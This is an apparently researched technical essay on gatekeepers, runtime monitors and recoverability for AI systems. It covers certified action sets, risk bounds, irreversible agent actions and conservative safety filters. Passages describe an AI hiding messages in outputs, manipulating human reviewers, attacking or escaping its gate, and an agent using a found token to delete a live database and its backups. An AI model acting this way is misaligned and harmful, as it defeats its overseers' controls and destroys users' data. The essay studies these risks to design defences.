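The proof assumes, but does not establish, that the AI can affect the outside world only through the listed actions. This is Anderson's "always invoked" condition. The guarantee is also weaker the more the listed actions allow. If one of the approved tools is a shell, which runs any command the AI types, the proof still shows that the AI used an approved tool, but that tool can do almost anything.

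Many useful agents need a shell, so some projects put the monitor below the level of tools. *Kairos* (2026) puts it where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, so it covers an effect however the agent produced it. A monitor at the level of tools covers only the actions an agent declares. *Tether* (2026) traces the requests that a running command makes to the kernel and infers from them what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file. These requests do not show exactly where each piece of data went, so Tether overapproximates. If a program reads a secret file and then sends a message, a monitor of this kind has to treat the message as possibly containing the secret. This approach is sound, but it blocks some harmless commands.

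Programs that an AI writes are harder to check, because they act after they have passed the gate. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block all dangerous programs and only those, where "dangerous" refers to what a program does. A finite blacklist cannot block all the dangerous ones. The title overstates the result, because a gate can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some safe ones. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way to do this, in which an AI system returns each answer with a proof that a machine can check. The gate does not have to determine whether a program is safe, because it rejects anything without a valid proof, including safe programs for which the AI found none.

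### Text and the people who read it

When an AI gives advice, the person who reads it is the one who acts. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to approve every output, and they acknowledge that this is difficult for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

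Their example of a medical diagnosis system shows how easily a world model can leave out the person who reads the output. The one they outline covers the human body and the environmental causes of disease, but not the doctor or patient who receives the diagnosis and decides what to do.

Modelling everything a person might do works for a pedestrian, who cannot run faster than a certain speed. It is much less promising for someone reading a persuasive message, because there is no comparable limit on what the message might lead them to do. The gate has to reject every message unless the model restricts what the reader might do, and someone must then justify that restriction. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and resistance to persuasion out of their guarantee.

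Outputs can also contain hidden messages. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a picture of a cat that looks fine but conceals harmful instructions. Such messages are provably hard to find and remove. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists limiting how much an AI can encode in its outputs as an open research problem.

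### Asking for the only correct answer

ARIA's proposal to demand a proof of uniqueness, which limits the AI to one bit per answer, avoids having to search for hidden messages.

Factorising a whole number into primes suits this well, because the answer is unique apart from the order of the factors, and a small program can check it. But an AI that chooses the order of ten different factors can convey almost 22 bits, since there are 3.6 million possible orders. The gate can prevent this by sorting the factors before anyone reads them. Some answers are hard to put into a standard form, such as a control program that could be written in many equivalent ways. The gate can keep such a program inside the box and let people ask it only questions that every equivalent version would answer identically, such as what to do next.

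Most practical problems have many different correct answers. If proving that one of them is the cheapest is too hard, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a weaker option, which is to limit how much information the AI's choice can carry. Suppose a power station's plan has 24 hourly settings, each with 1,000 possible levels. If every combination were acceptable, the plan could carry 239 bits, enough for about 30 characters of text. Allowing only four levels per setting would reduce this to 48 bits, but the station would follow demand less closely and waste fuel.

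An AI that answers a thousand questions at one bit each can convey 125 characters, so the gate must also limit the number of questions.

Requiring a single correct answer limits the AI's influence over that answer but does not make it safe. If the specification omits a hazard, the optimal plan may involve that hazard, and even an honest AI would return it. The method also does not apply to explanations, advice or essays, which have no single correct version.

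### Keeping the AI away from the gate

*Causality Laundering* (2026) restates Anderson's conditions for AI agents that use software tools. Its monitor runs in a separate process from the language model. The agent cannot change the rules, the tokens that grant it permissions, or the record of where data came from. With a gatekeeper, the AI must also be unable to change the world model, the safety specification and the sensor readings that the gatekeeper relies on.

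A separate process is only as secure as the kernel and hardware underneath it. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. A verified kernel such as seL4 is a much better foundation, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other companies' systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Engineers should therefore assume that a capable generator may attack its gate, as the red team attacked the HACMS quadcopter.

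Isolation cannot be complete, because the AI has to send its proposals and proofs to the gate. A malformed proof could exploit a bug in the program that reads it. This is one reason to verify both the proof checker, as Dalrymple planned for ARIA, and the code that receives the AI's messages.

An outsider may also try to take control of the AI by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor that can withdraw some of an agent's tools as soon as the agent reads from an untrusted source. For example, an agent that has opened an untrusted web page might lose the ability to send email. The monitor is far easier to analyse because it doesn't have to judge whether the page contained a malicious instruction.

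Human reviewers can be the weakest part of the gate. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system whose mathematically verified core decides whether an agent may use a tool. Some actions require a person's approval. The core checks that the approval exists and that the agent uses it only once, but it cannot check whether the reviewer judged correctly. An AI could therefore get a harmful action through the gate by persuading a reviewer to approve it, without altering the code.

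### A small checker and a large world model

A proof checker easily meets Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small. Dalrymple and colleagues put it at a few hundred lines of code, compared with about 10,000 for seL4. The proofs can be far too long for anyone to read. *Provably Safe AI*, another talk published by FAR.AI, compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

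The checker is only one part of a gatekeeper. It establishes that a proof is valid for a given specification and world model, which people also have to analyse. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs. The world model for the braking vehicle is two equations, but one for an electricity grid would have to describe thousands of machines and the customers who use them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, since an accurate one would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Treating people as a set of possible behaviours keeps the model short but makes the gatekeeper reject more.

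Smaller gates have the same problem to a lesser degree. Agenra's verified core relies on unverified code that passes calls to it, correct declarations of where data came from, and the behaviour of outside tools.

Even in a short specification, it can be hard to notice that a safety property rules nothing out. Moon and Varshney had language models write specifications and proofs for their agents. In some runs the model could read the agent's code, and for one agent it identified a field in the specification template that did not fit and left it blank. The safety property about that field then held automatically, just as the rule "every speed in the log is legal" holds for a vehicle that never logs its speed. The proof succeeded, and the specification passed all three automatic quality checks. Moon and Varshney propose another check to catch this particular error, but the case shows why people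 still have to read AI-written specifications.

### Why retries defeat a statistical test

In ARIA's original plan, AI systems would submit their outputs to a checker and keep revising them until it accepted. Repeated attempts are harmless if the checker is sound, because an invalid proof fails however often the AI submits one, but they are dangerous if the checker only estimates whether each output is safe.

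Suppose a statistical test wrongly admits each bad action with probability α, and the generator has only bad actions to offer. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α = 0.05, this gives the first section's figures of 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Wan and colleagues, who published this analysis in September 2026, point out that the generator doesn't need bad intent, because many AI systems routinely produce several candidates and try another when one fails. If the errors are not independent, the chance after 10 tries can be anything from 0.05, when the test errs on all 10 proposals or none, to 0.5, when it never errs on more than one.

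Limiting the number of tries helps against a naive generator but not against one that can predict the gate's errors. Such a generator could search its fifty bad actions for one the gate would admit, and submit only that one.

Wan and colleagues therefore have the gate certify a set of actions before it considers any proposal. The gate executes a proposal only if it is in this set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. An action is bad if it would violate the specification or leave the fallback unable to recover, and the set is sound if it contains no bad actions. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible generator, the chance of executing a bad proposal equals the chance that the set is unsound. This is because the gate can execute a bad proposal only if the set contains it, and the worst generator will propose a bad action whenever the set contains one.

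For the braking vehicle at 20 m/s, suppose the radar reads 44.5 m and is normally right to within 2 m. The gate assumes the worst case of 42.5 m and calculates that the vehicle can still stop in time after any acceleration up to about 1.2 m/s². Those accelerations form the set, which can contain an unrecoverable action only if the radar is wrong by more than 2 m. If that happens in 5% of readings, the risk for this decision is at most 5%, however many commands the generator tries, because they all depend on the same radar reading.

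### Adding up the risk

A system makes many decisions, and the risks accumulate. Let ᾱ be an upper limit on the chance that the certified set is unsound at one decision, whatever the generator has done before. Let η be the design-time risk, which is the chance that the safety argument for the fallback fails even though every set was sound. Wan and colleagues prove that

chance of a safety violation ≤ sum of ᾱ over all decisions + η

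With ᾱ = 0.05, the sum reaches 1 after 20 decisions, or two seconds of driving, and the bound is useless. They obtain a better one by separating errors in the state estimate from errors in the gate's calculation:

chance of a safety violation ≤ Γ + sum of ε over all decisions + η

Here Γ is the chance that, at some point during the run, the true state is outside the range the gate considers possible. ε is the chance that, at a single decision, the gate admits an action that is unsafe for at least one state in that range.

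The vehicle's gate makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. Suppose Γ is 0.001 and η is 0.0001. If the gate tests actions by random simulation and ε is one in a million for each decision, the ε terms add up to 0.036 and the total is 3.7%. If the gate uses a fixed calculation that always respects the range, ε is zero and the total is 0.11%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only for the state estimate.

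If a gate estimates 13 quantities and has an independent 95% range for each, all 13 ranges are right only 51% of the time. The error rates must also hold whichever AI model is in control. A developer who measures them with one model cannot assume they will hold for the next, which may steer the system into situations where the sensors do worse. This matters a great deal because developers replace models so often.

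The result also assumes that the generator can reach the actuators only through the gate. The generator may suggest actions for the gate to consider, as long as its suggestions can only shrink the certified set. The theorem covers a single gate. An agent with separate gates for files, email and web access would need a new analysis, because what one gate can infer about the situation then depends on what the others do. For example, reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless alone but leak the file when combined.

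### When safe and unsafe situations look alike

Sometimes a gate cannot determine whether an action is safe. Suppose the vehicle is 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the network outputs a command to hold that speed. This action is recoverable on a dry road, where the brakes achieve 5 m/s² and the vehicle needs a gap of 42 m, but not on a wet road, where they achieve 4 m/s² and it needs 52 m.

Wan and colleagues prove a limit on every possible gate in such a case:

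ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

- ᾱ is the highest chance, on the wet road, that the gate's set contains an unrecoverable action.
- β is the highest chance, on the dry road, that the gate refuses to let the vehicle hold its speed.
- δ measures how well the gate's observations distinguish the two roads. It is 0 if the roads look identical and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

The reasoning takes only a few steps. On the wet road, the gate may admit the command with probability at most ᾱ. Its behaviour can differ between the two roads only as far as its observations do, so on the dry road it admits the command with probability at most ᾱ + δ. It therefore refuses a safe command with probability at least 1 − ᾱ − δ. If ᾱ must not exceed 0.01, the limits are:

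| How well the gate can tell the roads apart (δ) | Safe commands it must refuse (β) |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99% |
| 0.3 | At least 69% |
| 0.9 | At least 9% |
| 0.99 | No minimum |

Taking more measurements can raise δ. For example, the vehicle might tap its brakes to test the road. But if the difference doesn't affect any available measurement, δ stays at zero no matter how many the gate takes.

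The vehicle can still be safe. Its designers can rule out wet roads by using it only indoors, or the gate can admit only commands that are safe on both wet and dry roads, or hand over to the fallback. But the gate cannot reliably admit the command on dry roads and refuse it on wet ones.

Gopinath (2026) argues in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that a specification should state what a system must be able to do as well as what it must not do, because a system that refuses every task satisfies a list of prohibitions. The inequality shows that some pairs of these requirements cannot be met together. A gate for DNA synthesis might receive the same sequence from a vaccine laboratory and from someone planning an attack. If the gate checks only the sequence, δ is zero, and a gate that stops 99% of the attackers also turns away at least 99% of the laboratories. To do better, the gate needs other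 information, such as who the customer is.

### Which AI systems keep the strengths of the defence pattern

The first section listed four strengths of the defence pattern. The way the AI acts on the world mostly determines how many of them a gatekeeper keeps.

| AI system | Can the gate cover every action? | Is the guarantee independent of the generator? | Is there a trusted fallback? | Is the world model simple? |
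|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed AI that writes software with proofs | Yes, if the box holds | Yes, with a sound checker | Usually the old software | Yes, for properties of the code |
| Learned controller for a vehicle | Yes | Yes, if the gate certifies sets | Often | Often |
| Learned controller for an electricity grid | Yes, for its control signals | Yes, if the gate certifies sets | Depends on the grid | No |
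| Agent with a short list of actions | Yes, if it has no other route | Yes, for rules about files and tools | Often refusal is enough | Yes, for those rules |
| Agent with a shell | Only at the system boundary | Only for effects the monitor can detect | Sometimes refusal is enough | Partly |
| Chatbot or adviser | No, because readers act on its text | No | It can decline to answer | No |

The gate's independence from the generator is the most valuable strength to keep, because Wan and colleagues put no limit on the generator's capability. A gate that meets their assumptions for today's AI model would also meet them for a much more capable one, provided that model cannot break the isolation. A chatbot has no such guarantee, because a more persuasive chatbot is more dangerous even if every message passes the same check.

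An office agent may be allowed to send email only to approved addresses, and engineers can prove that it keeps to this rule whatever the model inside it does. The agent could still persuade a colleague at an approved address to forward a message to someone else.

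## Recoverable states and irreversible actions

Most proofs about envelopes concern vehicles and aircraft, which can still brake or turn after a bad command. But nobody can recall a confidential message once a colleague has forwarded it. A gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI would have to judge both recoverable and irreversible actions, and the check that works for braking does not work for the message.

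### Reversible, recoverable and compensable

People who write about AI agents often use "reversible" for three different properties:

- An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state.
- It is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from then on.
- It is compensable if a further action can make good the harm, even though the earlier state does not return.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring a state exactly: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen the changed state or acted on it.

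A system can be safe even when its actions can't be reversed. A moving vehicle never recovers the fuel it burns, so hardly anything it does is reversible, but the Simplex proof still holds because the brakes can stop the vehicle. Restoring a device's earlier state doesn't guarantee safety either. Someone who switches off a patient's ventilator can switch it back on an hour later with the same settings, but the patient may have died by then.

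| Action | Reversible? | Recoverable? | Compensable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking hard on an empty road | No, but the vehicle loses only time and a little rubber | Yes | Yes, by driving on |
| Deleting the only backup | No | Only if the live data survive until someone makes a new backup | Partly, since a new backup lacks the old versions |
| Sending a payment | Only with help from the recipient or a bank | Yes, if the payer can afford the loss | Usually, by a refund |
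| Publishing a confidential document | Not once an outsider has read it | Depends on the contents | Sometimes, with money |
| Releasing a synthesised organism that spreads | No | Only with a countermeasure that works in time | Not for deaths |

Deleting the backup does no immediate harm, so the system is still in the safe set, but the system has left the recoverable set if the world model allows for disk failures. Whether the system can recover from disclosing the document depends on what the document contains. If it reveals a password, the owner can make the system safe again by changing the password before anyone uses it, even though the disclosure can't be undone, but no comparable fix exists if the document explains how to make a weapon.

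In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent had found an access token on a user's machine and sent a single command to Railway, the hosting provider. The command also wiped the backups, which were on the same volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway later recovered all the data, as its employee Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion was therefore reversible, but only with Railway's help, so it does not meet the condition that whoever acted can restore the data alone. Recovering the data also did not undo the 30-hour outage reported in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

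Compensation often doesn't fully undo an action. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. The total is over budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. An agent can also compensate for harm that never happened. If a payment request times out and the agent issues a refund without checking whether the payment went through, it may refund money that nobody paid. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is itself an operation that needs permissions and can fail.

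### Looking one step ahead or predicting every consequence

Runtime assurance can be lenient with an unverified controller because the fallback takes care of everything after the next step. A gate without a fallback has to do more. For a state x, a proposed action u and the recoverable set R, the two checks are:

Recoverability check: Reach(x, u) ⊆ R

Pre-execution check: P(harm at any time up to T, after u in state x) ≤ p, for every probability distribution the world model allows

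Here Reach(x, u) covers one control period, while T has to be long enough for all the consequences to appear. ARIA's original gatekeeper, as Dalrymple described it, had to check over the longer period. Where doing nothing is also dangerous, there may be no action that meets an absolute limit on harm, and Ammann's later thesis for the programme mentions limits on harm relative to doing nothing.

For the braking vehicle at 20 m/s, the recoverability check covers a tenth of a second of the network's behaviour and about four seconds of braking, which is easy to predict. Without a fallback, bounding the probability of a crash over an hour's drive would require a verifier to cover 36,000 commands from the network and everything that other road users might do in response. The recoverability check also covers the distant future, but engineers worked that part out when they computed R, using the behaviour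 of the brakes instead of the network.

A mistake in the model also does less harm when there is a fallback. Suppose the motor can accelerate the vehicle at 3.5 m/s², but the maximum in the model is 3 m/s². Over one control period, this error adds about 20 cm to the vehicle's stopping distance. A small margin covers that, and the next radar reading shows the vehicle's true position. An error about the brakes is more serious because the fallback depends on them. With an irreversible action, any error that hides the harm is as serious as an error about the brakes, because the gate detects the harm only when it is too late to act.

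### Is recoverability easier to verify than safety?

Ammann's defence of gatekeepers relies on this difference. The argument in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* has four premises:

1. The system has a fallback that can keep it safe from every state in some set.
2. The main controller does not have to be safe in the long run, provided it stays in that set.
3. The verifier needs to look only about two steps ahead, because the fallback can take over as soon as the system is about to leave the set.
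4. The verifier does not need a complete definition of safety, because it checks only whether the fallback could recover.

Even with the fourth premise, we still need to define safety. Mehmood and colleagues call a command recoverable if it can be followed by a sequence of commands, the last repeated forever, that keeps the system within its limits at every later step, whatever the disturbances. Recoverability, like safety, is therefore a claim about all future time.

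Ammann is right that proving a state recoverable is often easier than proving the main controller safe, which would mean covering everything a complicated network might do. A state is recoverable if one safe plan exists from it, and engineers can choose a simple plan, such as stopping. The plan must keep the system safe indefinitely, though. For a group of fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that do not intersect, to give people time to intervene. This is safe forever only in a model where the aircraft never run out of fuel.

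The other premises hold for many vehicles but fail in three situations.

There may be no fallback for an irreversible action. For example, nobody has a controller that can recover a released microbe or calm a bank run started by a false report.

Harm may appear only after a delay. Suppose insulin takes an hour to act and a pump can give a dose every five minutes. By the time the sensor shows the effect of the first dose, the pump may have given twelve more. Phan and colleagues' recoverable set for an artificial pancreas accounts for insulin already delivered, but only because the designers knew about the delay. If a new material slowly poisons a river and the world model does not include the poisoning, the monitor will report a recoverable state until it is too late to prevent the harm.

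A single action may also take the system out of the recoverable set. Publishing a document, for example, uses up the whole margin in one step, whereas acceleration reduces a vehicle's margin gradually, so the decision module has many chances to intervene.

If no fallback can help, the recoverability check becomes as hard as the pre-execution check. R then contains only states that lead to no harm even without intervention. To check whether the next state is in R, the gate has to predict all of the action's consequences before allowing it, so looking only two steps ahead saves no work.

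Sometimes an easier way to rule out a harm is to prove that a necessary step toward it cannot happen. Ammann argues that one can show a virus will not infect people, without simulating a human body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only harm that requires entry into human cells, so a virus that destroys crops would pass.

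Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, calls it "risible" to claim that sound models of this kind are feasible without being too broad to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds supports runtime monitoring but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This second objection is hasty, because the guarantee depends on a world model, and a monitor can detect when the world departs from that model. If the action is irreversible, however, the warning comes after it, when it may be too late to respond.

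### Estimating whether an action is reversible

A gate that treats irreversible actions differently has to recognise them. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways that reinforcement learning researchers have trained networks to do this. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to return the system to its starting point, and measured reversibility by that policy's estimated chance of success. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell which of two observations came first. If the order is always obvious, as with a whole vase and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. Thananjeyan and colleagues (2021) estimated the risk of a later safety violation and handed control to a recovery policy when that risk was high. Their estimate is closer to a measure of recoverability than of reversibility.

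Learned estimates like these can make an agent more careful, but a gate that relied on one would be as vulnerable to repeated attempts as any other statistical test.

Kang and colleagues use a handwritten table, rather than a learned model, to record which software tools undo which others. Before an AI agent makes a change, their program searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse it. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. A step that only compensates, such as a cancellation with a fee, scores less than a full reversal, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the change if that score is below 0.8.

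The tests covered six language models on simulated customer-service tasks in three industries. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. For airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models, while for retail tasks it fell by more than 0.2 for the two stronger ones. One plausible reason is that customers often want irreversible changes. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they do not show whether the refusals made the agents safer.

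Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software. They put 333 in the mildest of five classes, which covers read-only tools, and 115 in the most severe, which includes any intended disclosure to outsiders. These labels are drafts written with AI help. When one author reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, the new rating matched the old one for only 75 tools and was more severe for 67. The disagreements were partly about whether outsiders might observe a change and who could reverse it.

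They also replayed recorded agent runs to see which actions a gate based on these classes would have stopped for human approval. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. The gate stopped all 29, while a simple rule that asked before every change stopped 18. The gate caught the other 11 because it treated retrieving a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule.

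Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 MCP tools and found that the makers had labelled only 12.9% in a way that lets a gate tell whether a tool's changes are destructive. The standard labels also cannot describe how to undo a change.

### Making actions recoverable

Designers can often change the action instead of predicting its consequences. Railway responded to the PocketOS incident by delaying deletions. Its website already kept deleted data for 48 hours, but the agent had sent its command through an older interface that deleted immediately. Abdelwahab reports that the delay now applies to both, and to the backups. A deletion can therefore be reversed if someone notices it within 48 hours. The case also illustrates Anderson's "always invoked" condition, since the website's safeguard did not cover commands sent through the older interface.

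Another option is staged execution, in which the gate holds back irreversible actions until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) is such a system for AI agents. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then emails the customer, the system lets the bookings through at once because they can be cancelled, but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and discards the email. *Cordon* (2026) likewise holds external effects until it has validated the whole task.

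Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task had failed or changed:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 valid emails. The last row shows how much the results depend on correct labels, so the labels are part of the trusted computing base. Staging has two other limits. If a task ends with several irreversible actions on different services, the system must release them one after another, and a failure after the first leaves the task partly done. An email is also still final once sent. Staging gives the gate more information before sending, but only about the agent's own task. A negotiating agent, for example,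 cannot find out how the other side will react to an offer without making it.

Rollback restores an earlier state after something has gone wrong. Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. For longer tasks, programmers use sagas, in which each step has a compensating operation, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies them to AI agents. Rollback is still rare in research on agents with long-term memory, where *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of it in 27 of 435 works. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that one can always roll back what the agent knows, but only some of what it has done to the world. Restoring only the memory can make things worse, because the agent may repeat an action it no longer remembers. In the Atomix test, restarting from a checkpoint sent invalid emails for this reason.

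Rollback can also do damage when other people are working on the same data. In experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file erased what someone else had added after the agent's edit. Merging the changes preserved both when they were in separate paragraphs, but could not resolve overlapping edits. Deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but destroyed a row that another user had since added.

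Quotas leave each action irreversible but limit the total. Suppose an agent can pay out at most £1,000 a day, people check the accounts every week, and the company can afford to lose £10,000. The agent can lose at most £7,000 before someone notices, so the company can recover even if it never gets any of the money back. The quota must apply to all of the company's agents together, since ten agents with separate quotas could lose £70,000.

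Time-limited approval, with a switch to a safe mode if the verifier does not renew it, resembles the Simplex induction with a very long control period. For each period, the verifier has to show that the system stays in the safe set and ends in a state from which the safe mode works. Ideally, the verifier also shows that the system stays recoverable throughout, so that the fallback can take over mid-period. Ammann notes that a shorter period makes each verification easier but leaves less time for the next one. If a period lasts four hours and each verification takes six, the system spends at least a third of its time in safe mode.

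The effects of an AI's actions can outlast the time limit on its deployment. An organism released on the first day of a 30-day deployment continues to spread after the AI has shut down. The guarantee is useful only if the verifier either tracks such effects beyond the end of the deployment or forbids actions that cause them.

### Actions that resist every method

The hardest cases are actions that can do all their harm the first time, with no further help from the AI. Examples include publishing instructions for a weapon, releasing an organism that spreads, and letting an AI copy itself to an outside computer. A quota is useless when one action is enough. Rollback cannot undo changes to other people's memories or computers, and Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only available control is over what outsiders can see before they react. Delay and staging help only if people use the time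 to learn something. A test in a sealed laboratory may reveal that an organism is dangerous, but passing the test does not prove that it will be harmless outside.

For organisms, Ammann proposes preparing the fallback in advance. Researchers would identify DNA fragments that could help a pathogen enter human cells and develop antibodies against each one. Clinics would be able to make the antibodies on site, and a network would monitor the environment for the fragments. Synthesis machines would not make any fragment for which researchers could not find an antibody. If all this worked and the antibodies reached people before the disease did, a release would be recoverable. Ammann acknowledges that the plan is beyond current capabilities.

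Steve Omohundro, who also worked on the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, suggests a much simpler gate in a reply to Ammann. It would let the machine make only the sequences on a list that a biosafety board considers safe. It would refuse all others, including any that might have become medicines, so it would not have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence might do.

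## What a conservative envelope costs

Every practical envelope is conservative to some degree, meaning that it rejects some actions that would have been safe. For example, a DNA synthesiser that makes only approved sequences also rejects many harmless ones. Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance lets a designer sidestep the usual trade-off between performance and safety. This is true of the main controller, whose designers can concentrate on performance, but the trade-off remains at the edge of the recoverable set, where someone has to decide how much the gate blocks.

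### Why envelopes refuse safe actions

One reason is that the world model uses worst-case values. The braking vehicle, travelling at 20 m/s, has to switch to its fallback 43.2 m from the obstacle if its brakes achieve 5 m/s². If its engineers can guarantee only 3 m/s² because some roads are slippery, stopping from 20.3 m/s takes 68.7 m and the switching gap grows to 70.7 m. Most roads would still allow 5 m/s², and on those the vehicle brakes 27.5 m too early. It would have covered that distance in 1.4 seconds, and if the obstacle moves away in that time, the braking was unnecessary.

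The assumption also limits the vehicle's speed on an empty road. If the radar reaches 60 m, the vehicle must be able to stop within 60 m. Allowing for one control period at constant speed, braking at 5 m/s² permits 24 m/s (86 km/h), and braking at 3 m/s² permits 18.7 m/s (67 km/h). At the lower speed, a ten-kilometre trip takes two minutes longer, even in dry weather. A sensor that measures the road's grip could recover most of the lost time, but only as far as it can tell the roads apart, because of the limit α + β + δ ≥ 1.

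Uncertainty about the vehicle's own state has a similar effect, since the gate must allow for every state that fits the sensor readings. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work on filters that reason about probable states. That work found that the filters can be less conservative when their inference is better.

The gate's calculations can add to the uncertainty. A program that computes all possible futures usually encloses them in a simple shape, such as a box, and then treats every point in the box as a possible starting point for the next step. Suppose the true region is a square that turns by 45 degrees per step, and the program draws an upright square around it at each step. The sides of the computed square grow by 41% per step, so after ten steps they are 32 times too long, although the true region has not grown.

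*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) cites this "wrapping effect" as a drawback of methods that compute possible futures, but it also describes drawbacks of the alternatives. Filters based on barrier functions can make commands oscillate rapidly and must solve an optimisation problem while the system runs. Designs that blend two controllers are hard to verify. The paper favours Simplex where computing power is scarce and deadlines are tight.

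A cautious fallback also makes the gate reject more commands, because the gate evaluates each command by what would happen if the fallback took over. Suppose the vehicle must never stop on a railway crossing 10 m wide. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m to stop, and every control period at constant speed moves its stopping point 2 m further. Eventually the next command would put the stopping point on the tracks, so the gate rejects it. The vehicle can never cross, although another 0.6 seconds at the same speed would put the stopping point beyond the tracks.

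*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews this problem and an algorithm called gatekeeper (not ARIA's design), which reduces it by trying several switching times instead of only the next one. It could find the plan "drive on for 0.6 seconds, then brake". *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that also simulates the main controller's own path and leaves the command unchanged if that path satisfies the constraints. Both methods depend on predicting the main controller. The network might still brake halfway across the tracks and stop the vehicle there, so the gate has to carry out the plan it checked, not the network's latest command.

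Performance also suffers while the fallback is in control. In the simulated rover of Phan and colleagues, when the rover is moving at full speed, the fallback takes over if the nearest obstacle is less than 41 cm away. It returns control only when every obstacle is at least 81 cm away. The gap between these distances prevents rapid switching but keeps the fallback in control for longer. In the 456 runs with an intervention, the fallback was in control for an average of 15.6 seconds, longer than the network's average run of about 14 seconds. A design that never returned control would lose the rest of the mission.

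Retraining the network reduces the number of interventions, but a network can also avoid unsafe actions by failing to make progress. After 20,000 updates, the number of test runs in which the rover's network proposed unrecoverable actions fell from 100 to 79 out of 1,000, but the number that timed out rose from 35 to 49. After 71,000 updates, these numbers had fallen to 8 and 22, respectively.

### Refusals in a simulated maze

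*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement of conservatism. In the simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block somewhere in it that only the camera can detect. A learned filter checks each action, a set of five pushes, and brakes the ball if it rejects the action. The team labels an action hazardous if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

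The filter does not use the camera image directly. A neural network called an encoder first compresses the image and the ball's motion into a short list of numbers. If two situations produce the same numbers, the filter has to treat them alike, even if the action is safe in one and hazardous in the other. The team tested three sources for these numbers:

- the planner's own encoder, trained without safety labels
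- a version of that encoder trained to predict safety as well
- a separate encoder trained only on safety labels

Mootz and colleagues measure how badly an encoder mixes up safe and hazardous actions by grouping similar situations and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazard, a filter that makes a single decision per cell can stop the hazard only by refusing the nine safe actions too. They prove that to stop every hazard in the data, such a filter must refuse at least the safe actions that share a cell with a hazard. These made up about 96% of safe actions for the planner's encoder and 45% for the separate one.

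The filters that the team actually ran can make different decisions within a cell, so they refuse much less. The team set each one to let through about 2% of hazards:

| Filter's input | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's encoder | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Encoder also trained on safety | 32% | 32% | 1% |
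| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 72% | 7% |
| True positions from the simulator | 26% | 74% | 3% |

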